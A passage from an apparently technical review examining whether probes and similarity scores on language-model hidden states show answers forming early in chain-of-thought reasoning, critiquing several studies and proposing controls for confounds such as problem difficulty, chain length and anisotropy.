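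BERT's results are consistent with this. Using only the text of the question, BERT predicted Llama's success on Olympiad with 69.1% accuracy. That is 19 points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 26 points for the probe, even though BERT had no access to Llama's computation. On Cn-k12, BERT was 16 points above guessing and the probe was 19. On AQuA, BERT was about as accurate as guessing. The datasets where a question's wording best predicts Llama's success are therefore also the ones with flat curves and high similarity.

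Afzal and colleagues' probe beat BERT on every dataset before generation, and they argue that the hidden states therefore contain information about intermediate calculations that the text alone can't supply. But a much larger and newer model may simply represent a question's difficulty better than BERT does. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted human difficulty ratings with correlations above 0.8, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a method based on word frequencies and 0.15 for question length. On GPT-OSS-20B, their probe also predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. A probe that only measures difficulty should therefore beat BERT.

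### Evidence from repeated attempts

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) also used one chain per problem. It tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, half from its two easiest difficulty levels and half from its two hardest. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer would be correct. Problem difficulty could explain much of this early signal, though David interprets it as the model assessing its own progress.

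Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success for every easy problem and failure for every hard one would have been right 76.5% of the time without using any hidden states. David also reports that within each group, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant as the chain grew, which resembles Llama's flat curves on Olympiad and Cn-k12.

Another measure, AUROC, suggests that David's probe did detect more than the split between easy and hard problems. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful chain above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 over all problems, 0.77 among the easy ones and 0.72 among the hard ones. But problems within each group still differ in difficulty, so even the within-group scores don't show that the probe had learned anything about the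 particular attempt.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why studies like these can't separate the two. An AUROC computed over all chains is a mixture:

AUROC (all pairs) = λ × AUROC (same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (different problems)

where λ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both chains come from the same problem. With one chain per problem, λ is zero, and the score reflects only how well the probe ranks different problems. Afzal and colleagues report accuracy instead of AUROC, but the same limitation applies, because deterministic decoding gave them exactly one chain per problem.

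Bulut closely reconstructed David's test with public data that included 256 chains for each of 128 MATH problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Over all problems, the probe scored 0.849 after four tokens, almost the same as David's result. Bulut then took the 22 problems with enough successes and failures and used the same probe to compare chains for the same problem. The score was 0.496 and stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. A second probe, trained on differences between attempts, found only a small signal on average, and the evidence for it was strongest in three problems where failures were rare.

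Bulut's results also cast some doubt on the rival explanation. The score over all problems fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token and to about 0.55 from the thirty-second. If information about difficulty always faded that quickly, it couldn't keep Llama's curve flat to the end of the chain. But the studies differ in ways that might matter. Afzal and colleagues used a middle layer, a nonlinear probe and 10,000 training problems for each dataset, whereas David's method uses a linear probe on the last layer and Bulut had only 128 distinct problems. In David's own data, the score stayed around 0.8 past the hundredth token. Information about difficulty may plausibly last longer in Llama's middle layers, but checking this directly would require several sampled chains for each problem.

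Difficulty doesn't always explain the whole effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. It finds that hidden states help predict whether an answer will be right before the model gives it, and that leaving difficulty out of the baseline makes this improvement look about three times as large. On a logic task, however, hidden states still helped when the question was held fixed. So they can contain some information about whether a particular attempt will succeed, but Afzal and colleagues' data can't show whether Llama's hidden states do.

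### What could have raised the similarity scores

Difficulty explains the flat curves better than it explains the SVCCA scores. SVCCA averages over the retained directions, so a feature that occupies one of 200 directions can raise the score by at most 0.005. Difficulty might well be such a feature. The paper's explanation has the same problem, since the choice of a final answer may also occupy only a few directions. A difference between datasets that is large enough to see on a plot probably involves many directions.

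Features that go along with difficulty could create lasting differences between problems. A competition problem about geometry differs from one about number theory in vocabulary, notation and the kind of steps it requires, and those differences last throughout the chain. AQuA's problems are all algebra, so they may differ less in these ways. On this account, a more varied dataset would have higher similarity between early and final states, whether or not the model had solved anything.

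The 512-token limit could produce the same pattern more directly. When a chain hits the limit, its "final" state comes from the middle of the reasoning, so it may well resemble earlier states more than the end of a completed answer does. Afzal and colleagues don't report how many chains hit the limit. In David's study, which had the same limit, 566 of 1,500 chains did. Olympiad has the longest chains on average and AQuA the shortest, so the limit probably affected Olympiad most and AQuA least.

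The 512-token limit might also help explain the probe results. A chain without an answer presumably counted as a failure, so predicting success partly meant predicting whether Llama would finish within the limit. The question alone gives some indication of that. Recomputing the similarity scores and the probe's accuracy on only the completed chains would show how much of the pattern remains.

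## Shallow features that produce similarity, and controls for them

Several shallow features, including the limit on chain length, could raise a similarity score before a model has computed its answer. The score alone doesn't show which feature raised it. But each feature would have an effect that early computation wouldn't, so an experimenter can test for it.

| Shallow feature | Control | Expected if the model already has its answer | Expected if the feature explains the score |
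|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs contain the same question | Swap in the final state of a near-identical question with a different answer | The original final state is closer | Both final states are about equally close |
| The later text contains the earlier text | Score the similarity of the two texts without using the model | The hidden states become similar sooner than the texts do | The two scores rise together |
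| Topic | Compare different questions that have the same answer | They are closer than questions with different answers | They are no closer |
| Difficulty | Compare only questions that the model solves equally often | The score holds up | The score falls |
| Length and position | Cut chains of equal length at the same token | The score holds up | The score falls |
| Kind of token at the cut | Move the cut a few tokens, to another kind of token | The score hardly changes | The score changes sharply |
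| Answer template | Put the same template after other questions | The original final state is closer | Any question's final state is about as close |
| Directions that nearly all states share | Remove the mean and the dominant directions | The original final state remains closer than others | The score drops to the level of unrelated states |
| Simple features that dominate the variance | Regress out the similarity of the inputs | Some similarity remains | Little remains |

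### Shared text, topic and difficulty

Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and the chain of thought another 300. The hidden state 30% of the way through the chain can draw on 190 tokens, while the final state can draw on all 400. By the 90% point, the earlier state can draw on 370 of those 400. This overlap alone would make similarity to the final state rise steadily along the chain. To check for this, an experimenter can compare the text up to each point with the full text, for instance by the share of words they have in common, and plot the result beside the similarity of the hidden states. A jump that appears in the hidden states but not in the texts would need another explanation, and early computation is one candidate.

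The stratified-sampling problem, without its four options, can help separate similarity due to the question from similarity due to the answer. The original problem is to sample 45 of 900 students across three grades, and the answer is 15, 10 and 20. Raising the sample to 90 changes one number in the question and makes the answer 30, 20 and 40. If Llama already has its answer at 30% of the original chain, its state at that point should be closer to its state at the end of that chain than to its state at the end of the chain for the altered question.

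In that test, the number 45 appears in only one of the two questions, which could by itself produce a difference in similarity. A second variant helps control for this by keeping the sample at 45 but doubling the number of students in each grade, so the answer is again 15, 10 and 20. If shared wording drives the similarity, the original early state should be closer to the final state of the variant with a sample of 90, which describes the same school, whereas early computation should bring it closer to that of the doubled school, which has the same answer. Greater similarity to the doubled school would be hard to explain by wording. The opposite result would be weaker evidence against early computation, since the toy cases showed that a similarity score can miss an answer that accounts for little of the variance.

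In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of topic and language. They had GPT-5 write out 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps on 20 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They then ran the texts through several open models and averaged the last-layer states over each step. In Qwen3 0.6B, texts in the same language had a mean cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.30 for texts on the same topic and 0.26 for texts with the same logic. About a quarter of the pairs that share a topic or a logic also share a language, which accounts for roughly 0.2 of both the topic and logic figures, so neither topic nor logic seems to add much similarity.

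Scrambling the order of the steps barely changed these scores, so whole-state similarity can stay high even when the steps no longer lead from premises to conclusion. Zhou and colleagues did find an effect of logic when they compared the change from one step to the next instead of the states themselves. The mean cosine between changes was 0.17 for texts with the same logic, 0.07 for the same topic and 0.08 for the same language, and scrambling reduced the figure for logic to 0.02. The models were reading finished arguments rather than solving problems, so the experiment can't show when an answer forms.

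Difficulty probably matters more indirectly, because harder problems tend to need longer chains, and length can raise the score too.

### Position, length, cut points and templates

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school math problems in numbered steps, and recorded the activations just before each "Step" marker. A linear probe could identify the activations before Step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and those before later steps with over 90% accuracy in deeper layers. Activations in the base model, which had no instruction or reasoning training, had much the same structure, so information about progress through a solution seems to be a general feature of these activations.

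States from late steps were also much more alike than states from early ones. In correct solutions by the instruction-tuned version, the average cosine was 0.28 between the first two steps and 0.81 between the last two. The figures for incorrect solutions were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.83. Similarity scores hardly distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, whereas a classifier trained on late-step states did so with an AUROC of up to 0.87. An incorrect solution can also settle on its answer early, so these results don't rule out early computation, but being near the end of the solution would produce the same rise in similarity.

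Differences in chain length can also raise SVCCA and CKA scores. Suppose one problem's chain has 100 tokens and another's has 400. Cuts at 30% fall at tokens 30 and 120, and the chains end at tokens 100 and 400. The second chain's position is four times the first's at both points, so any trace of token position in the hidden states counts as similarity under both measures.

The token at the cut also affects similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four older language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. In each model, a few dimensions of the hidden states, which they call rogue dimensions, took distinctive values at full stops, at the first token of the text, or at both. If an experimenter always cuts at the end of a sentence, early and final states will tend to have similar values in these dimensions, whatever the problem is.

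Templates have a similar effect. Some experimenters append the same words to every prefix, such as "The final answer is", and record the state at the last word, so the states they compare follow the same phrase. Layout may matter too. When Sun and colleagues let the model choose its own layout, its states had a mean cosine of only about 0.41 with those from the fixed layout, and a CKA of about 0.48. Some of that gap may come from differences in the solutions. Yet probes trained on the fixed layout still predicted the step number in the free one, with best-layer accuracies between 0.83 and 0.93, so the states can keep this information even when a change of format greatly lowers their similarity.

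### Directions that nearly all hidden states share

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Hidden states are much more similar to each other than that, a property called anisotropy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares average cosines in transformers with those of evenly spread vectors and finds that the transformers' values are very unlikely to arise by chance.

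A few dimensions can cause this. In layer 11 of XLNet, another older model, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.98 between randomly chosen tokens, and one of the 768 dimensions contributed more than 99% of it. In such a layer, a cosine of 0.98 between an early state and a final state would not be evidence that the model already had its answer.

Subtracting the mean isn't always enough to fix this, because some rogue dimensions also have high variance. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed three dimensions from GPT-2's last layer, similarity over the other 765 explained only 23% of the variation in the original cosines. CKA could have the same problem, because it gives more weight to high-variance directions. Setting the rogue dimensions to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the predicted words.

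Massive activations are a more extreme case. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few values in a model's hidden states can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their size stays largely constant whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that setting these values to zero severely damages the model's performance, but replacing them with their average does no significant harm. The model depends on them, but they carry almost no information about the particular problem. They aren't confined to older models, as *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as pervasive.

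Massive activations distort comparisons of reasoning steps most when the experimenter averages the states of all tokens in a prefix. Every average then includes the first token's enormous constant values, so the cosine similarity is close to 1. Massive activations can also lower the similarity when a prefix ends at the first full stop, because the state there may be unlike any later one.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested three corrections: standardizing each dimension (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation), removing the top principal components, and comparing ranks instead of raw values. Standardizing made cosine similarities match human ratings of word similarity most closely. But any of these corrections might remove or weaken the answer's signal in the activations. An experimenter can check by training a probe to predict the answer from the activations before and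 after the correction. If the probe's accuracy drops, a low corrected score is weak evidence about early computation.

### Simple features that take up most of the variance

In the toy model, the topic had nine times the variance of the answer. Real networks can have similar ratios. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on 32-bit strings to output the value of one bit and whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The network learned both tasks perfectly. But according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the single bit explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the odd-or-even feature explained only around 5%.

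The harder feature was at least as important despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about whether the sum was odd or even by pushing its activations along the corresponding direction, and this took a smaller push than reversing its answer about the single bit. But when they kept only the two largest principal components, the network still reported the single bit perfectly, while its accuracy on the sum fell to chance. SVCCA's 90% cut-off discarded the toy model's answer in the same way.

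This bias can also make comparisons between networks misleading. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA, to compare a network trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained on only one of them. The network trained on both looked very similar to the one trained only on the easy task and very different from the one trained only on the hard task. For the same reason, an early reasoning state might resemble a final state even when it has all the easy features but lacks the hard ones.

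It is uncertain how far this carries over to large language models. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in small transformers, but also some exceptions. In certain image classifiers, shape took up more variance than colour, even though colour is easier to learn, and one combination of training methods slightly favoured hard features. Features with more possible values also tended to take up more variance near the output, so a numerical answer may be easier to detect with a similarity score than a yes or no. An experimenter can measure what share of the variance in the final states the answer explains by regressing those states on it.

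### Untrained models, matched models and regression

An untrained model with the same architecture but random weights hasn't solved any of the problems. If its similarity scores on the same partial and finished chains look like the trained model's, the text and the architecture are enough to explain the scores.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers made two useless copies of an image classifier by adding heavy random noise to its weights. In the first layer, over 20 images, the CKA between these copies was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the working classifier and a version retrained on a similar set of images. The scores largely reflected the images, because images that are similar as inputs are also similar in the first layer of almost any network.

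Their correction takes CKA's table of similarities between examples, K, builds a second one, K₀, from the raw inputs and subtracts as much of it as fits:

K′ = K − αK₀

where α is the number that makes the remainder as small as possible in squared error. They then compute CKA from the remainders. This reduced the score for the two useless copies to 0.43 and the score for the related classifiers to 0.72, which puts them in the right order.

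For reasoning steps, K₀ could come from a text-only comparison of the questions and early prefixes. But in a test on a classifier with eight blocks of layers, Cui and colleagues could reliably tell related networks from random ones in the first four blocks and almost never in the last four, even with the correction. Studies of reasoning often use middle or late layers. The correction can also remove similarity that comes from the answers, because questions with similar wording often have similar answers.

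A trained model may beat an untrained one just because it represents the topic better, so a closer control is a model that lacks only the ability in question. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) used such controls for models that reason in hidden states instead of text. One such model, Coconut, feeds its hidden states back in as "thoughts". Earlier researchers had interpreted patterns in these thoughts as a search along several paths through a graph. A control with the same training schedule, but with learned placeholder tokens in place of the feedback, showed the same patterns. Removing all of Coconut's thoughts lowered its accuracy on the graph task only from 98.0% to 97.8%.

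Aswal and colleagues also found that thoughts with little influence on a model's output were often nearly static from one step to the next. This favours the inference from similarity, since very high similarity may sometimes be a sign that the steps have little effect on the output. But it took interventions to find out which thoughts had little influence.

### A defence of deep-layer cosine

*Finding the Evidence* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cosine between deep hidden states does reflect shared reasoning. Its method, DEAR, trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, focusing on the tokens that matter most. DEAR first marks the points where the student is most uncertain, which the paper calls decisions. It then finds other tokens whose last-layer states have a high cosine with a decision's, on the theory that these tokens contain the intermediate results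 the decision depends on. The paper gives three arguments for using cosine this way.

Two hidden states with a high cosine can still give different predictions. The output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a fixed matrix to score every possible next token, so predictions become nearly the same as the cosine approaches 1, but 0.98 may not be close enough. In the earlier example with a large shared offset, two states had that cosine even though they deviated in opposite directions. If one deviation puts "yes" ahead of "no" by three points on the output layer's scale and the other does the reverse, the model gives "yes" a 95% chance against "no" in one state and 5% in the other. Even when two states give the same prediction, it covers only the next token, and both can predict "the" in chains that lead to different answers. The link between cosine and prediction also doesn't apply directly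 to middle layers, such as the one Afzal and colleagues used.

Another argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in hidden-state space. Xiao and colleagues infer that a token's structural role takes up only a small part of this space and that reasoning content dominates the rest. If so, the hidden states for two uses of "therefore" in different derivations should differ, while those for a "therefore" and a calculation in the same derivation should be similar. But the hypothesis doesn't imply how much variance each concept accounts for, and in XLNet a single dimension determined almost the entire cosine. The last-layer results of Zhou and colleagues are also evidence against this inference, since language mattered far more than logic. In the data of Sun, Dong and colleagues, the first two steps of a derivation had a cosine of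 only 0.28.

The argument is more plausible for ranking tokens within one response, which is what DEAR does. Language and topic stay the same throughout the response, so they do less to distinguish its tokens, and reasoning content could account for more of the ranking. This supports comparing scores within a chain more than treating a high score as meaningful in itself.

Xiao and colleagues' remaining argument is that probes find mostly semantic and functional information in deep layers. They acknowledge that the original evidence came from a different kind of model, but say later work confirmed it for models that generate text. The larger problem is that a probe can pick out a feature with little variance, whereas cosine weights every feature by its size. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardization, the late layers of the models they tested matched human ratings of word similarity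 about as well as the middle layers did. The information was there, but raw cosine, the measure DEAR uses, had obscured it.

The method does seem to help in training, but the evidence for the cosine part is weak. In one setup, the student averaged 20.07% over six mathematics benchmarks when DEAR chose the additional tokens by both cosine and disagreement with the teacher, and 19.36% when it used disagreement alone. About two-thirds of that difference came from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. With eight attempts at each problem, the gain was about seven more correct answers out of 240. The ablation also doesn't compare cosine with a shallow alternative, such as choosing tokens that are close to a decision in the text. Xiao and colleagues write that causal intervention would strengthen the support for their account.

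Even if all three arguments held, they would show only that two tokens belong to the same piece of reasoning. DEAR is designed to find tokens where the student is confident and wrong, so a high cosine similarity with a decision doesn't mean that the correct intermediate result is present, let alone the final answer.

### How much a control is worth

The value of a high score depends on how often it would occur anyway. In terms of odds,

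odds of early computation after a high score = odds before × P(high score | early computation) / P(high score | no early computation)

Suppose a model is equally likely to have its answer early or not, and high similarity occurs in 90% of cases where it does and 70% of cases where it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so observing high similarity raises the probability that the model has its answer early from 50% to 56%. If controls cut the 70% to 20% and leave the 90% unchanged, the ratio becomes 4.5 and the probability rises to 82%.

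| Illustrative case | High score if the answer is early | High score if it isn't | Belief after a high score | Belief after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Good controls | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Controls that also remove part of the answer | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |

The last row is probably more realistic for methods that delete directions or regress out the inputs, because these methods can weaken a real signal along with the false ones. A high score is then still fairly strong evidence of early computation, but a low score is much weaker evidence against it than it would be with better controls.

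Subtracting the mean and comparing with final states from other questions both control for directions that all states share, so passing both is little more evidence than passing one. The pair of altered school problems tests something different because it changes the answer and the wording separately.

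## Other similarity studies, including repeated runs of one task

Afzal and colleagues compared different points along a chain of thought. Researchers can also run the same task several times and compare the model's activations across runs at the same step. The runs share a question, but what the model has written and read since then can differ.

### Similar states and similar behaviour

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) used this design to study Llama-3.1-70B as an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools. The model answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that often requires combining facts from several documents. At each step it wrote a thought, chose an action (search, retrieve a document or finish) and read the result. They chose 50 easy yes-or-no comparisons and 50 hard questions that need at least two retrievals, and ran each question ten times,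 sampling tokens with enough randomness for the runs to diverge.

At every step they recorded the hidden state of the last token the model wrote. For each question they then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs, which makes 45 pairs for ten runs. They call the property that this score is meant to capture "representational commitment". To measure how stable the agent's behaviour was, they used the coefficient of variation of run length:

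variability = standard deviation of the number of steps / mean number of steps

Runs of 12 and 13 steps give a low value, and runs of 5 and 25 steps a high one.

At step 4, in a middle layer, questions whose runs had more similar hidden states also tended to have runs of more uniform length. The correlation between similarity and variability in length was −0.35 across the 94 questions with enough data. Variability in the quartile of questions with the highest similarity was about a quarter of that in the lowest quartile. The correlation still leaves nearly 90% of the variation between questions unexplained. A constant offset in the hidden states can't easily explain the correlation, because it would raise the cosine for every question.

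Mehta and Datta found the step and layer by scanning 55 combinations, but the result still holds after correcting for that search. The association also appeared in two other models and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated reasoning steps.

| Model | Benchmark | Step | Layer | Correlation with variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | 40 | −0.35 |
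| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | 64 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | HotpotQA | 4 | 16 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | 72 | −0.83 |

They fixed the expected direction, but not the layer, before the replications, so the effect sizes in the last three rows are probably somewhat inflated. Qwen and Phi-3 also answered the same 100 questions as Llama, so some property of those questions could produce the effect in all three models.

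The most important alternative explanation is that some runs retrieved the same documents, which should make both their hidden states and their behavior similar. Mehta and Datta used TF-IDF, which scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight, to measure the overlap between the texts that different runs had retrieved. This overlap had a correlation of −0.63 with variability and predicted the agent's stability considerably better than its hidden states did. After they controlled for the overlap, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

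That control might remove too much. If the model settles on an interpretation at step 2, it will tend to search for the same things in every run, so the overlap in retrieved text is partly a result of settling. Controlling only for which documents the runs had retrieved left a correlation of −0.31. It would help to run the experiment Mehta and Datta suggest, in which every run gets the same documents and only the reasoning varies.

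Runs that finish at the same step could also produce the association, and Mehta and Datta don't report a control for this. Only 65 questions had at least two runs with a recorded state at step 5, so for about a third of the questions nearly all runs had apparently ended by step 4. In those questions, the state at step 4 would usually come after the model had decided to finish. The states would then be alike and the run lengths uniform, whether or not the model had settled on anything earlier. This would fit the fact that the expected association doesn't appear at steps 1 and 2.

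When Mehta and Datta controlled for accuracy and for whether a question was labeled easy or hard, the correlation strengthened to −0.45. But it was −0.57 for the easy questions alone and −0.02 for the hard ones. The measure was therefore almost uncorrelated with stability on the hard questions, where settling too early would seem most dangerous.

Similarity also did not predict whether the runs gave the same answer (correlation −0.13, which could be chance). This is the study's most relevant result for whether similarity is evidence of an early answer, because if similar states at step 4 meant that the runs already shared an answer, their final answers should have agreed more often. The test isn't very sensitive, because Llama answered 64 of the questions correctly in all ten runs, so agreement varied only to a limited extent.

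### Prompting the agent to settle

Mehta and Datta also tried to change how settled the agent was. At step 3, they added an instruction to commit to a specific reasoning strategy, state it and not switch. For comparison, they added either a filler of the same length, which told the model to carry on as normal, or nothing. All three conditions shared the same text before the step 3 addition.

| | Nothing added | Filler | Commitment prompt |
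|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between runs at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variability in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The commitment prompt lowered variability by 28% compared with the filler, but by only 15% compared with the ordinary agent, and the 15% reduction wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So part of the 28% comes from the filler, which seems to have made the agent slightly less stable.

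The filler results are a problem for any use of similarity as a measure of how settled a model is. Adding the same neutral words to every run raised the cosine from 0.922 to 0.979, so shared text was enough to make the hidden states more alike. Run lengths became, if anything, more variable. The commitment prompt raised similarity further and did reduce variability, but it also changed the context's wording and tone and asked the model to write the same kind of sentence next in every run. The experiment can't separate these effects from a change in how settled the model was.

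Committing didn't make the agent more accurate. The four questions that the ordinary agent got consistently wrong stayed wrong, and accuracy tended to fall slightly on the questions where variability fell most. Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt in general because it can reinforce a mistaken interpretation. They also tried to make the agent more consistent by adding a vector to its hidden states, in a test on five questions. Variability fell on two of them and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other three.

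### Right answers and wrong ones

Similarity is at best an imperfect sign of stable behaviour, and it is a worse sign of a correct answer. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that Llama usually got right with 21 that it usually got wrong while repeating the same answer. The average similarity at step 4 was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The states in the wrong group were no less alike, even though its run lengths varied about twice as much.

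Many of the answers to those 21 questions may have been correct but worded differently from the reference, though, which would make the overlap in similarity unsurprising. The scoring rule that seems to define the groups accepted only answers that closely matched the reference text, and Llama's accuracy under it was 70%. For the prompt experiment, Mehta and Datta also accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference. Under this looser rule, the ordinary agent scored 92% and got only four of 100 questions consistently wrong.

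Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, had Qwen3-4B write ten solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and compared the last-layer hidden states of solutions to the same problem. Just before the marker that opens the final answer, pairs of correct solutions had more similar states than pairs that included an incorrect one. Where the answer begins, the states of correct solutions were almost identical. At the last token of the response, the two kinds of pair overlapped in similarity, and Wang and colleagues attribute any similarity there to formatting.

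But two correct solutions always have the same answer, while two incorrect ones often don't, so the measure might detect agreement rather than correctness. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate figure for pairs that share a wrong answer, though such pairs aren't rare. On one competition problem, a model trained without their method gave the correct answer in 11 of 32 attempts and the same wrong answer, 291, in 8. If the states in those eight attempts were as similar to each other as the states in the eleven correct ones, similarity would indicate which answer the model was about to write, but not whether that answer was right.

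Correct solutions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.84 just before the answer marker, but only about 0.4 during the reasoning. These solutions all reached the same answer, so sharing an answer doesn't make the states very similar until the end. The answer could still be present earlier if it accounted for little of the variance, as in the toy model.

Wang and colleagues then turned the similarity into a training signal. To the usual reinforcement learning objective they added a small term that rewards a high cosine between correct solutions just before the answer marker:

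total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × (1 − average cosine between correct solutions)

With λ at 0.001, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.2%, and two other model sizes gained 3.8 and 5.4 points. On the four benchmarks used to compare variants, rewarding similarity between correct solutions added 7.9 points, while rewarding it between all solutions added only 0.9, so making hidden states alike helped little unless the solutions were correct. The gain depends heavily on λ. Halving it cut the gain to 2.0 points, and multiplying it by five led to a loss. Some of the 7.9 points may be luck, although the same λ also worked for the other two models.

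Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, compared the reasoning with the correct answer itself. Guo ran Qwen3-8B on solutions to MATH problems written by Qwen2.5-32B. After each step, Guo averaged Qwen3-8B's token representations over the question and the reasoning so far, and computed the cosine similarity between this average and the average for the correct answer. The similarity generally rose as the reasoning went on, but it barely separated chains that ended correctly from those that didn't. So a chain can move closer to the correct answer by this measure and still end with a different one.

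Guo's notation suggests that the averages might use the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors for each token before any layer has processed them. If so, a chain could move closer to a numerical answer just by containing more numbers, which could explain the rise.

Guo had more success with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. At each position in the correct answer, with the preceding answer tokens supplied, the entropy is

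H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

summed over every token v in the vocabulary, and Guo averaged this over the whole answer. Entropy fell steadily in chains that ended correctly. In chains that ended incorrectly it fell less or stayed flat, and on the harder subjects it sometimes rose. The measure looks more useful than cosine, but Guo compared averages over different sets of problems, so the difference between correct and incorrect chains could partly reflect difficulty. It also requires the correct answer, which a model in use doesn't have.

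### Movement from one token to the next

Mehta and Datta's score compares separate runs, so it can't show when a single chain settles on an answer. Furuya and Tanimura come closer by measuring the distance between neighbouring tokens' hidden states, which tended to be larger in correct chains. Their score, StALT, averages this distance over the chain and gives the most weight to the layers that change a token's state most.

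They report that the size of the movement is much more informative than its direction, because a version of the score using cosine similarity did far worse. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the cosine version had an AUROC of 0.16 to 0.19 for three Qwen3 models. But an AUROC of 0.16 means the measure ranks a correct chain below an incorrect one 84% of the time, so reversing it makes it a good predictor. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the three models, with the cosine reversed and shorter chains counted as more likely to be correct.

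| Problems | StALT | Cosine between neighbouring tokens, reversed | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.81–0.84 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.82–0.83 |
| MATH-500 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and mathematics | 0.77–0.80 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.73–0.78 |

Distance still does better than cosine on two of the three sets, but it ties on GSM8K. The two measures are also closely related. For states x and y,

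‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos(x, y)

so the distance depends on the direction of the states as well as on their length.

For claims about settling, the sign of the cosine result matters more than how the two measures compare. In these models, chains whose neighbouring states were more alike were more often wrong. Hidden states that barely change are therefore not a sign that the model has found the right answer and is only writing it out, since they could equally come from a model that is repeating itself.

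Chain length predicted success about as well as StALT did. To test whether StALT was only reflecting length, Furuya and Tanimura compared chains of roughly equal length from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, and StALT still had some predictive value. Problem difficulty is harder to rule out, because the AUROCs pool chains from different problems. Bulut's results showed that a score can do well on pooled data even when it doesn't distinguish between two attempts at the same problem. StALT had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.69 on MATH-500 after only the first quarter of the tokens, which is consistent with it partly reflecting difficulty.

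StALT also performed much worse outside the Qwen3 family. On MATH-500 it reached 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B and about 0.55 for two models without reasoning training, although it reached 0.72 for SmolLM3-3B, another small reasoning model.

### Early steps that resemble the conclusion

The shape of a similarity curve depends on which vectors are compared. Hidden states tend to grow more alike towards the end of a solution, but Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found the reverse with text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate small model computes from a passage's wording. They sampled 64 reasoning chains for each of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, using Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They compared the embedding of each step with that of the conclusion, the text the model writes after it finishes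 reasoning. The first step was the most similar to the conclusion, and similarity declined over the later steps.

Liao and colleagues infer that the first step largely sets the course of the reasoning. But their definition of a step could produce much of this pattern. Each step after the first begins with "Alternatively", so the later steps are by definition where the model tries something else. The first step usually sets up the problem, and the conclusion summarizes the problem and its solution, so the two would share wording even if the model had no answer until much later. Also comparing each step with the question would show how much of the similarity comes from restating the problem.

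Their other experiments are better evidence that the beginning matters. They stopped the reasoning after the first step and had the model write its conclusion. When that answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full chain was 40% lower on average. The drop was 43% on the hardest problems they used and 33% on the easiest, so difficulty doesn't explain all of it. Some chains still reached the right answer even though stopping after the first step would have given a wrong one.

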